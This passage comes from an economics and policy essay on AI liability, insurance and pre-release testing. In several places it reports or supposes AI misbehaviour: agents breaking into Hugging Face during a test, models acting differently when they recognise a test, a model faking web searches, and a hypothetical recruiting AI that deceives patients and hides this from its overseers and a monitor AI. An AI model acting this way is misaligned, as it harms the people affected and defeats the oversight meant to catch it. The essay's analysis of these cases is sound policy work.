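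The cleanest test comes from *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), in which the Supreme Court limited when a parent company must pay to clean up a subsidiary's pollution. The ruling gave some parents more protection than their regional courts had allowed and changed little for others. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Pat Akey and Ian Appel, 2021) compares the two groups before and after the ruling and finds that toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% at subsidiaries whose parents gained protection. The companies appeared to have invested less in pollution control, and higher production did not seem to explain the increase.

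An increase of 5% to 9% is far smaller than the twentyfold risk in the formula. But the subsidiaries still had their own assets to lose and were subject to environmental regulation. The study also measured routine pollution rather than rare disasters. It is good evidence that firms take less care when someone else bears the loss, but it cannot show how large the effect would be for a catastrophe.

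No comparable study exists for AI. If the industry follows the same pattern, the riskiest uses of AI will tend to end up with start-ups that have few assets to lose. Thousands of firms already modify other companies' models, and a person who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model may own almost nothing that a victim could claim.

### What developers could pay

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked whether frontier developers could survive a $20 billion judgment. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, chose that amount because it is roughly the most cover one company can buy commercially. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily have paid, since their assets and yearly revenues were in the hundreds of billions. Trout thought start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere could plausibly go bankrupt. Anthropic, whose revenue was then running at about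 $2 billion a year, might have gone bankrupt too unless it could raise more money from investors.

Anthropic's finances have since changed greatly. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the figure at $131 billion. The sale in November raised another $81.3 billion, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026), though existing shareholders had planned to sell some of the shares. SpaceX, which also develops AI models, raised $75 billion in its share sale in June.

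Victims could not count on all of this money. Tully lists $630 billion of Anthropic's contracts for computing power, and the company cannot cancel 70% of them by value. If a disaster bankrupted Anthropic, its suppliers would claim against the same assets as the victims.

The value of a company's shares is an even less reliable source of compensation. Anthropic's offer price valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*), and the next day its value briefly passed $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Most of that value rests on profits that investors expect in the future. The company could sell new shares to pay damages, but investors might buy very few of them after its model had caused a catastrophe. A catastrophe caused by another developer's model might have the same effect. Anthropic's filing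 lists a serious safety incident involving any frontier AI among the risks to its business (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

Insurance adds little at this scale. Trout puts the combined surplus of American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, which backs their policies on everything from cars to factories. Existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payout on any single claim. Anthropic warns in its filing that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

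The table applies the formula to two firms, one with $200 billion and one with $1 billion. It shows the probability of disaster each firm would tolerate, as a multiple of the ideal probability, if a lawsuit were certain. If the chance of a lawsuit were 50%, every number would double. The largest loss, $16 trillion, is the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers's 2020 estimate of what Covid-19 would cost the United States.

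| Size of disaster | Firm with $1 billion | Firm with $200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 | 1 |
| $20 billion | 20 | 1 |
| $1 trillion | 1,000 | 5 |
| $16 trillion | 16,000 | 80 |

The richest developers could therefore pay for disasters much larger than anything AI has caused so far, but not for a pandemic. A small firm with access to a dangerous model could not pay for even a much smaller disaster.

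Trout objects that the judgment-proof model counts only the assets a firm has now and ignores the future profits it would lose in a bankruptcy. Those profits matter for deterrence. If a disaster would wipe out $2 trillion of share value, the owners have that much to lose, even though victims could never collect it. Using $2 trillion in place of the firm's assets lowers the ratio of harm to potential loss from 80 to 8 for a $16 trillion disaster, and the model then predicts no shortfall in care for a $1 trillion disaster.

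But a company falling behind its rivals has fewer future profits to protect and may gamble to catch up. A company that expects a government bailout also has less to fear. Trout concludes that the race for market share probably distorts developers' decisions more than any shortage of assets does, and doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash to cover a major accident.

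Human extinction is the most extreme case. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, quotes the company's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". After extinction, nobody would be left to sue, so q would be zero, and the threat of damages for the event itself could not motivate any care. The people who run a developer would die too, so they have a strong reason to avoid extinction even without liability law. But that reason reflects the value of their own and their families' lives, not those of eight billion others. Liability might still help indirectly. Trout expects that preventing smaller catastrophes would also make extinction less likely, to the extent that the two risks are correlated.

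### Small and distant losses

A company that could pay for a harm many times over may still never be sued for it. If an AI shopping assistant leads a million customers to each spend $20 more than they needed to, the total loss is $20 million, but no customer gains by suing over $20. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan list the usual obstacles for such victims: the cost of litigation, the lawyer's share of any award, and long delays in court. A class action lets many victims sue together, but their claims have to be similar enough, and many American consumer contracts prohibit class actions.

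If the company has a 1% chance of facing a claim for the full loss, it tolerates 100 times the ideal probability of harm. Schmitz considered correcting for this by dividing damages by the chance of suit, which would turn the $20 million loss into a $2 billion award. Anthropic could pay that, but a start-up could not. Larger awards make up for missed lawsuits only if the defendant can pay them, so they work badly for harms that are both huge and hard to trace.

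Distance also makes lawsuits less likely. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. The case did not go ahead, but it raised the question of which country's courts and laws would apply. In another example, a firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model, and the chatbot gives patients false information. The patients may have a fairly clear claim against the local firm, but it is unsettled whether the American developer is responsible.

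### Several causes of one injury

A victim normally has to show that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. Ben-Shahar contrasts this backward-looking test with asking whether the conduct made the injury more likely. Conduct can meet the first test without meeting the second, as in an American case from 1899 in which a tree fell on a speeding streetcar as it passed. The streetcar would have escaped at a lower speed, but speeding does not make trees more likely to hit streetcars, and the court did not blame the accident on the speed.

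The backward-looking test may often leave too much harm from AI uncompensated. Suppose heavy use of a chatbot raises psychiatric emergencies among a group of users from 1,000 a year to 1,400, and nobody can tell which 400 are extra. The chance that the chatbot caused any particular case is 29%. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, so all 1,400 users could lose, and the developer would pay nothing for the 400 emergencies its chatbot caused. If the number had risen to 2,500, the chance would be 60% and every user could win, including the 1,000 who would have fallen ill anyway. Some scholars propose that the defendant pay each victim a share of the loss equal to the probability that the defendant caused it.

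Ben-Shahar explains that when courts do not hold injurers liable for harm they could have prevented, injurers take too little care and may also do too much of the activity, since it looks cheaper than it is. But under strict liability, making injurers pay for harm they could not have prevented can drive out worthwhile activities.

Cause can be even harder to establish when AI agents from several companies interact. If many firms' trading agents react to one another and crash a market, the crash might have happened without any one of them. Trout thinks developers are unlikely to be liable for such harms because the cause is so hard to attribute. Even when only one system is involved, the companies hold much of the evidence, and Tran argues that the opacity of modern models and the number of firms behind them put victims at a persistent disadvantage.

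### A criminal between the developer and the victim

Courts also ask whether a cause was close enough to the injury, a requirement called proximate cause. A deliberate crime by somebody else often breaks that connection. If a fraudster uses a model to write convincing messages, the victim has a strong claim against the fraudster but may be unable to collect, because the fraudster is anonymous, abroad or penniless. The developer could pay, but the claim against it is doubtful.

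Under American law, a defendant can remain liable for harm caused by someone else's crime if the likelihood of that crime was what made the defendant's conduct careless. A typical example is a landlord who ignores a broken front-door lock despite frequent burglaries. Similarly, a developer that knows its model can help novices make biological weapons, and releases it without reasonable safeguards, may not be able to put all the blame on a terrorist who uses it. A developer whose model only corrected a fraudster's grammar would have a much better defence.

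How a developer releases its model affects what a victim can prove. If the model is closed, the developer's records may show who asked the model for help and whether the developer ignored warning signs. Developers of open-weight models have no such records, so victims may never learn which model a criminal used.

### Losses that tort law does not compensate

Negligence law mainly compensates bodily injury and property damage. In the United States and England, people who lose only money usually cannot recover it from a careless stranger. If an AI agent wrecks a power station's turbines, the station's owner can claim for the damage, but shops that lose a week's sales without power usually cannot claim for their losses, even if those add up to more than the turbines.

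Other losses involve no legal wrong. A company that replaces its translators with AI may owe them severance pay, but neither it nor the developer has to pay for the years of lower earnings that follow. If synthetic news makes people trust accurate reporting less, no particular person has a claim for the damage to public debate.

Awards can also fall short for injuries the law does recognise. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan cite research finding that most victims of nonfatal injuries do not receive full compensation. In most American states, damages for a death largely cover what the relatives have lost, rather than what life was worth to the person who died.

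These gaps weaken the incentive to take care, just as missed lawsuits do. If courts award only a fraction d of the harm, the ratio becomes h/(q·min(dh, y)). A firm with ample assets that is sued half the time and pays for a quarter of the harm tolerates eight times the ideal probability of an accident.

### Which AI harms courts can reach

Liability works best when a known victim suffers a measurable injury and can identify a solvent company that caused it. These are also the easiest cases to insure. Tran notes that major insurers are already piloting policies for losses from chatbots' false statements. At the other extreme, Tran places slow, diffuse harms that involve many countries. Tran compares these to climate change and other environmental damage too large for insurance markets to absorb.

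| Harm | Main obstacle to a lawsuit | Can courts reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnostic system misses a tumour | Showing that earlier treatment would have helped | Usually |
| A user dies by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot | Showing that the chatbot was a cause | Sometimes |
| A shopping assistant overcharges a million people slightly | Combining the claims | Sometimes |
| A fraudster uses a model to steal someone's savings | Finding the fraudster, or tying the developer to a foreseeable crime | Rarely against the developer |
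| A cyberattack by an AI agent stops trade for a week | Most losses are purely financial | Only in part |
| Many firms' agents crash a market together | No single cause | Mostly not |
| Workers lose their jobs to AI | No legal wrong | No |
| A terrorist starts a pandemic with a model's help | Proof of cause, then damages far beyond anyone's assets | Only in small part |

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was one of the easier cases for liability, even though it involved autonomous agents. The victim was a single company, no customer or criminal stood between it and OpenAI, and OpenAI could afford to pay for the loss. If someone had instead downloaded an open-weight model and let it attack thousands of small websites, each owner would have lost less and might not have known whom to sue.

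## Who knows how dangerous a model is

A company that would certainly have to pay for a disaster still takes too little care if it underestimates the chance of one. Courts and regulators also need to understand the risk to judge a company's precautions or write sensible rules. With general-purpose AI, the developer, the deployer and the regulator each know things that the others don't, and nobody knows some of the most important facts.

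### What each party can see

The developer knows most about the model itself, including what data it used, what safety problems came up in training and how the model did on internal tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI, developers keep much of this to themselves, partly for good reasons such as security. Outsiders can't find out by repeating the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Leading companies also use models internally that are more capable than any they have released.

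Those internal models are the hardest for a regulator to see. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators have no independent way to learn which internal systems exist, what they can do or what the company uses them for. A legal power to demand documents helps little if the regulator doesn't know which companies to ask. After an accident, the regulator may learn what happened but not what led up to it.

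The deployer knows the setting in which a model is used. A hospital, for example, knows which patients it scans, whether a radiologist checks every result and what happens to a patient whose tumour the system misses. The developer sees none of this, but the hospital depends on its suppliers for facts about the model. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives an example from EU law. The deployer of a high-risk system may have to assess how the system affects people's privacy, and must rely on the provider's information to do it.

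A regulator's advantage is that it can compare companies. If hospitals, banks and schools all use the same model, a fault in it may cause trouble in all of them. Each deployer might notice a few odd results, but a regulator that collected everyone's reports could see the pattern. The regulator usually sees the pattern late, however, because most reports arrive after something has gone wrong.

### Private knowledge and private error

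Liability gives a company a reason to act on what it knows about its model's dangers, even if regulators don't have that information. Suppose a developer notices that its model refuses fewer dangerous requests late in long conversations. If the developer expects to pay for the resulting harm, it has a reason to fix the problem.

Weil (2025), a legal scholar who helped design a liability bill in Rhode Island, builds on this point in *The case for AI liability*. Experts disagree widely about how dangerous AI is, so legislators may write rules that are far too weak or far too strict. An approval system has the same problem, because officials must decide in advance which risks are acceptable. Under liability, nobody has to settle the question beforehand, because what a company pays depends on the harm that occurs. Weil adds that a company has little reason to do more than a rule requires, or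 to keep improving a product once it is approved.

A developer's incentive to look for dangers depends on the type of liability. Under strict liability, a developer gains by finding a danger early, because it will pay for the harm whether or not it knew. Under negligence, finding the danger also makes the harm foreseeable, which strengthens a later lawsuit against the developer. A developer may therefore prefer not to test, unless courts treat a failure to test as careless in itself.

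Regulation works better than liability when companies don't know about a danger, ignore it or hide it. Shavell's extension covers the first case, using the example of a health agency that understands a chemical better than the factories using it. A company may ignore a warning because its managers are optimistic or because a rival is about to release a competing model. A company that hides a danger still knows about it, but victims are less likely to sue.

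### When nobody knows the danger

In Shavell's models, either the injurer or the regulator knows the risk, but with a new kind of AI model, perhaps neither does. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study this case with a single developer that chooses an algorithm's novelty, ℓ. A more novel algorithm is more useful, but its side effects are less predictable.

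If all N households use the algorithm, each gains a benefit proportional to u(ℓ) and suffers harm proportional to φ², where φ is a random number that tends to be further from zero for more novel algorithms. The developer has no competitors, so it charges users the full value of the benefit. It suffers only the same harm as one household, so it takes into account φ² of the total harm to society, (N + 1)φ².

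The developer can release the algorithm to everyone immediately or try it first on a tiny group, which reveals φ exactly. It can then release the algorithm or withdraw it. Let σ²(ℓ) be the expected value of φ² before any test. Society does best to test first whenever

(N + 1)σ²(ℓ) > u(ℓ),

but an unregulated developer does so only when σ²(ℓ) > u(ℓ). With a large population, it will skip many tests that it should run. It also releases some algorithms after a test has shown that they do more harm than good.

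Requiring a regulator's approval corrects the developer's decision about whether to release a product, but not its choice of design. Suppose one design would be worth $9 billion to users and do $1 billion of harm, while a bolder one would be worth $10 billion and do $8 billion of harm. Both do more good than harm, so the regulator would approve either. The developer picks the bolder design because it brings in an extra $1 billion, and society ends up $6 billion worse off than it would have been with the other design. Mandatory testing without liability also fails, because a developer that doesn't pay for harm may release the product however bad the test results are.

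Full liability solves both problems, because the developer's profit then equals the net benefit to society. But suppose the developer can lose no more than its revenue, and its algorithm would earn $10 billion but has a 10% chance of doing $200 billion of harm. The expected harm is $20 billion, so nobody should release the algorithm untested. The developer, however, expects to pay only $1 billion (10% of $10 billion), so it releases it.

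A mandatory test removes this gamble. If the test shows that the algorithm is dangerous, the developer withdraws it, because releasing it would mean earning $10 billion, paying $10 billion in damages and suffering a little of the harm itself. If the algorithm is safe, the developer releases it. The limit on liability no longer distorts the decision, because an algorithm that does more harm than its revenue isn't worth releasing anyway.

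Combining testing with liability therefore leads to the best outcome whenever testing is worthwhile. It falls slightly short overall because some algorithms are so predictable that society would do better to release them at once. That loss is small if the test is short compared with the product's life. Guerreiro and colleagues see it as an advantage that developers would not need anyone's permission to release an algorithm.

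The argument requires a test that reveals the harm while causing almost none, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. A developer can test an open-weight model privately, but that won't show what people will do with it after they remove its safeguards, and by then nobody can recall the copies.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) reached a different conclusion in a revised version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. They now assume that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society and that a test leaves some uncertainty. A developer that puts the chance of the $200 billion harm at 1% expects to pay $2 billion even under unlimited liability. It therefore releases a product that society, which puts the chance at 10%, would hold back.

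Even after a test, limited liability doesn't make a developer bear the full expected harm. If a 6% chance of the same $200 billion harm remains, the expected harm is $12 billion, but a developer that can lose only its $10 billion of revenue expects to pay $600 million.

A fee based on the regulator's own estimate of the harm would discourage such releases, but it would not lead developers to run trials of the right size. An optimistic developer expects its product to prove safe, so it overvalues the trial and runs it on too many people. To correct for this, the regulator would have to charge optimistic developers more, and they would then pretend to be pessimistic.

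In the revised model, the regulator does best to limit the number of people in the trial and then use the results to approve or forbid a full release. If a release can't be undone, the regulator should allow or forbid it at the start. The paper treats Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a voluntary version of such a trial.

Weil's argument and the revised model lead to opposite conclusions about disagreement over risk. Weil is right that lawmakers can impose liability without agreeing on how large the danger is. But a company's precautions depend on its own estimate of the danger, so liability works badly if that estimate is too low. Approval depends on the regulator's estimate, and the revised model uses society's beliefs to evaluate every outcome. If the true chance of the $200 billion harm were 1% but the regulator thought it was 10%, the regulator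 would block a product worth $10 billion with an expected harm of only $2 billion.

The choice therefore depends on whose mistakes would be worse. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators and the two broadly agree about the risk.

### Waiting to learn

Society might also learn about a danger simply by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider an economy in which every sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. With probability μ, the new technology will eventually cause a disaster, after which it does damage in every sector that uses it. Some sectors will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster is good news, and μ falls according to

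dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ),

where λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive if one is coming. A sector should switch when its immediate gain in output exceeds μλη times what it would lose by being stuck with the technology after a disaster, where η is the probability of getting stuck. The sectors with the least potential for damage should go first.

In the numerical example, μ starts at 20%, the disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half the sectors using the technology could not switch back. Damage would range from one to five times a sector's output. μ falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40.

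If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption should take about 40 years. By the model's formula, no sector should switch for the first 18 years. If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year, the first sectors should switch after about nine years, but the last only after almost 60.

Faster progress can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Less is also lost by waiting, since more of the total benefit lies far in the future. This holds only when the damage would be large. In sectors where the technology would still produce more than it destroys, faster progress is a reason to adopt it faster.

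Firms that bear only part of the damage from AI adopt it too early, and the wrong sectors may adopt it first. A social media company, for example, might profit from AI that spreads disinformation and be among the first to use it. A single tax on all uses would delay adoption everywhere but wouldn't change which sectors go first. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore favour taxes that differ by sector or, if regulators know too little to set them, a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors. Their model supports regulating uses, while Guerreiro and colleagues' model supports regulating the developer.

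The long delays depend on an assumption that society learns equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover harms only through use. In this model, AI brings a benefit b in each of two periods and, with probability μ, does a larger damage d. The second period counts for δ times as much as the first. If society can reverse its decision, immediate full adoption is best when

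μ < (1 + δ)b/(d + δb).

(The working paper mistakenly has a minus sign in the denominator.) With b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, the limit is 39%. If society could learn nothing from use, it should adopt only when μ is below 25%. When μ is between 25% and 39%, society accepts an expected loss in the first period to find out whether AI is harmful. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has made a similar case for "ship product and learn".

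Gans finds that if adoption is irreversible, learning through use should make an optimistic society more cautious. A pessimistic society, which would otherwise have avoided AI, may want to try it on a small scale.

Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that society might learn something from early use, and that faster adoption could be best if rules can prevent misuse. Their figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrations rather than forecasts. They chose the 20% starting probability by doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk.

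Whether a model's dangers are easier to discover before release or during use depends on the harm. Laboratory tests can measure whether a model helps novices to make a pathogen, and learning this from experience would be too dangerous. But researchers can't test in advance how ten years of chatbots will affect the way children learn. This favours testing before release for irreversible dangers that tests can detect, and monitoring use closely for many of the others.

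### Rules that produce information

Some rules aim mainly to produce knowledge that regulators and courts can use later. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes California's frontier AI law, SB 53, this way. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. Legislators can then write stricter rules with a better idea of what they need to prevent.

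Many frontier developers have published safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they will add if a model has them. A regulator can compare these promises across companies. A court can use them to judge whether a developer took reasonable care, since a developer that skipped its own announced test will struggle to argue that the test was unreasonable. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the frameworks differ in the risks they cover and usually set no numerical limit on risk. Outsiders have done little to check whether companies follow them, and a company worried about lawsuits can keep its promises vague.

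Incident reports help a regulator spot a fault that appears at several companies. They can also show a court that a developer knew about a problem before it hurt another victim. In Shavell's model, they raise q, the chance that victims will sue. Whistleblower protection brings out facts that a company would rather not report, which is especially useful for models the company never releases. Outside testing gives the regulator and the developer the same results and may narrow the disagreement that makes liability ineffective in Guerreiro and colleagues' revised model.

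For internal models, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) recommends that companies report capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. It also warns that developers may treat any such list as the most they need to disclose.

A disclosure rule can make a company learn something it didn't know. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) proposes that designers of important decision-making systems calculate an error profile, and that deployers obtain and publish it. For the hospital's system, the profile might show how often it misses tumours in younger and older patients. The designer has the data and skill to work this out, and publishing the result reveals no legitimate trade secret.

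Liability can also discourage disclosure, because a plaintiff could use any report of a danger as evidence. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) warned that companies without legal protection may have strong reasons to suppress what they know. They also worried that detailed accounts of a threat could help attackers, and suggested publishing general findings and sharing the details only with trusted technical bodies.

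Giving a company complete immunity for any danger it reports would weaken its reason to prevent the harm. A narrower protection could stop plaintiffs from using the report as evidence while letting them prove the same facts from other company records.

### How well tests predict behaviour in use

The best recent evidence on testing comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details and had a newer model write the next reply. They used these replies to predict how often the newer model would misbehave after release, and compared the predictions with how often it did. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

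When the frequency of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether it rose or fell 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, was correct 54% of the time, little better than chance. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the study, including deception about tool use, the new method correctly predicted the direction of about 84% of changes this large.

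Predicting exact rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. They blame most of their largest errors on differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers may be able to reduce.

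Outsiders can't fully repeat this kind of test, because only the developer has recent conversations with its own users. When the researchers used a public collection of older chats, they correctly predicted about 64% of the time which of two models would misbehave less in a given category. An outside tester without private data would therefore know considerably less than the company it was checking.

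Other tests can mislead because they examine a model apart from the product built on it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) finds that the format of a test can change measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points, and that testing a model alone doesn't accurately show how it will behave as an agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that researchers had fine-tuned to sound warm. Their error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher, with errors that included unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about the same as more reliable models on standard tests. A medical software firm or a hospital therefore still needs to test its own version, even if the developer's results were good. Models also often recognise that they are being tested, as *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) found in some of its scenarios, and may then behave differently.

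Rare failures are the hardest to find by sampling. If a model fails catastrophically once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has less than a 10% chance of including a failure. A service that handled 100 million conversations would have about ten on average. Developers can look for rare dangers more directly by choosing risky prompts on purpose or testing whether a model has a dangerous skill, but these tests don't measure how often the harm will occur. For catastrophic risks, a good test result therefore leaves the kind of uncertainty under which limited liability fails in Guerreiro and colleagues' revised model.

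## Proposals to make liability work for catastrophic harm

When a catastrophe costs more than a company owns, damages come too late to prevent the harm and are too small to cover it. Several scholars have proposed changing who pays or when. A court could make the company pay earlier, after a smaller accident. A legislature could require insurance or capital before a release, make rival developers cover the shortfall, or have the government put a price on the risk.

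### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes holding AI companies strictly liable and adding punitive damages when an accident could easily have been far worse. American courts award punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation, mainly for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would use them to make a company pay for risking a catastrophe that did not happen.

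In Weil's example, an AI system recruits patients for a trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from its human overseers and from a second AI system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm. The system's goals happened to be narrow, but the people who deployed it probably couldn't have been confident of that beforehand. Suppose the jury decides that deploying it carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm was $2 billion, which is divided among the 100 participants, so each would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as $100,000 for their injuries.

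This sum gives the company the right incentive only if a smaller accident was certain to happen and end in a successful lawsuit. Let r be the probability of that, p the probability of the catastrophe and H its cost. To make the company expect to pay pH, the court has to award pH/r. If the drug-trial failure had a 10% chance of happening, the award should be $20 billion. If it had a 1% chance, the award should be $200 billion. A company with assets of y can't pay more than y, so the method fully works only when

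pH/r ≤ y, which means r/p ≥ H/y.

Warning accidents must be at least H/y times as likely as the catastrophe. The same ratio describes how much extra risk a firm would tolerate under ordinary strict liability. For a $1 trillion disaster, it is five for a developer with $200 billion and 1,000 for a firm with $1 billion. Weil's method therefore requires the most warning accidents, relative to catastrophes, for the firms that ordinary liability deters least.

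Weil accepts that the method fails if developers are confident that no warning accident will come before a catastrophe. The likelihood of such an accident depends on the danger. A misaligned system may well misbehave on a small scale before it does so on a large scale, and OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face without causing a catastrophe. But a terrorist who gets a model's help with a pathogen may do nothing that leads to a lawsuit until the pathogen spreads.

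A company might also prevent the small accidents that serve as warnings without making the catastrophe less likely. If juries awarded p × H without dividing by r, a developer could halve its expected damages by halving the number of small accidents. For example, it might train its system not to deceive patients without fixing the underlying fault. Weil sees no strong reason to expect this but lists it as a way the proposal could fail.

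The award also depends on a probability that nobody can measure. A jury that put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02% would award $200 million in the drug-trial case, and one that put it at 2% would award $20 billion. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects these estimates to vary widely and suggests that companies may find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in safety research. Weil replies that every policy against catastrophic risk depends on some estimate of how large the risk is. A regulator has to make that estimate before anything has gone wrong, while a jury has seen how a particular system failed.

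That answers the objection that juries know less than regulators, but it doesn't make their awards predictable. A developer deciding whether to release a model can look up a regulation, but it has to guess what a jury might award several years later.

American law would have to change as well. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant to approve them when they are a high multiple of the compensation. In Weil's example, they are 200 times the compensation. Weil thinks state courts have the power to reform the doctrine. Legislation would work better, because the damages can influence a company only if it expects them.

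### Minimum assets and compulsory insurance

Lawmakers could instead exclude companies that could not pay. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares two ways of doing this.

A minimum asset requirement keeps out the poorest injurers, who would take the least care. It doesn't make the others more careful, and it excludes some people whose activity is worth the risk. In Shavell's model, the best requirement is therefore always lower than the full harm.

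Compulsory insurance can improve both decisions. Suppose a person with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, the person expects to pay $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, which is closer to the $10,000 of expected harm. And if the insurer can see how careful its customers are, a customer who cuts the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves $500 in premiums. The same precaution would save an uninsured person only $100.

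If the insurer can't observe how much care people take, insurance leads them to take less. Someone with $200,000 who might do $1 million of harm could lose all $200,000 in an accident. After paying a $30,000 premium that doesn't depend on care, the same person has only $170,000 left to lose and so takes less care. In that case, requiring people to hold a minimum amount of assets may work better than requiring them to buy insurance.

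Shavell adds that firms can often borrow against future profits to pay their premiums, so compulsory insurance need not shut out worthwhile businesses. When victims are strangers to the firm and insurers can observe how careful the firm is, the best rule is to require insurance for the full harm. No frontier developer could buy enough insurance to cover a catastrophe in full. A single company can obtain roughly $20 billion of cover commercially, which is 2% of the harm from a $1 trillion disaster.

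Texas provides the best evidence on what such a rule does. A 2001 law made oil and gas producers buy private cover for damage beyond their own assets. Insurers based premiums on a producer's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Producers came under the rule as they renewed their annual licences, starting in March 2002. They could not choose their renewal month, so the economist Judson Boomhower could compare producers already under the rule with those not yet under it.

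Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small producers cut output and did much less environmental damage. The *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* gives the details:

- In the rule's first year, 14.9% of producers left the industry, compared with 9.2% the year before.
- Among the smallest fifth, the share that left rose from 16.5% to 28.3%. Among the largest fifth it barely moved, from 7.0% to 7.1%.
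- Departing producers had been abandoning about 16 wells a month for somebody else to plug. That fell to about three.
- Violations of state rules fell by about 23%.

Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. The rule therefore worked partly by making producers more careful and partly by driving out the worst ones.

An insurer in Texas could look up a producer's past violations. Four-fifths of the producers also had annual revenue below about $1.05 million, so even modest cover was large compared with what they owned. AI insurers have no record of past catastrophes to consult, and the leading developers look more like the large Texan producers, whose behaviour hardly changed. Small firms that modify powerful models are the closest match to the small producers. A similar rule might push the riskiest of these firms out of business and send their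 customers to the largest developers. That shift was an improvement in Texas because the larger companies were safer, but nobody has shown that larger AI developers are safer. The rule would also miss anyone who downloads an open-weight model and never applies for a licence.

### Insurers as private regulators

Shavell's result implies that the effect of insurance depends heavily on what insurers can observe. In a 2025 study of insurance and frontier AI, Trout examines when insurers would monitor companies closely enough to reduce harm. An insured company has less to lose from an accident and so less reason to prevent one, which economists call moral hazard. Insurance makes the public safer only if the insurer's inspections, conditions and premiums more than offset this effect.

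Trout finds that insurers put in the most effort when they have a few large customers and could lose a lot on each. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes led to more of it, while cover for disasters such as oil spills appeared to reduce them.

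Specialist insurers also do better than general ones. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers only the nuclear industry, employs nuclear engineers to inspect power plants and bases each plant's premium on what they find. Most of the success stories come from mutuals, which are insurers owned by their customers. A mutual's customers benefit directly when it prevents accidents, whereas an ordinary insurer may spend money making a customer safer and then lose that customer to a competitor offering a lower price.

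The liability rule matters too, because an insurer can cut its costs either by preventing accidents or by making lawsuits harder to win. Some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who hide damaging information about their customers' security. Strict liability leaves less to dispute in court than negligence does. Under negligence, courts often judge a company by the standards of its industry, so an insurer that covered every developer might prefer those standards to stay low.

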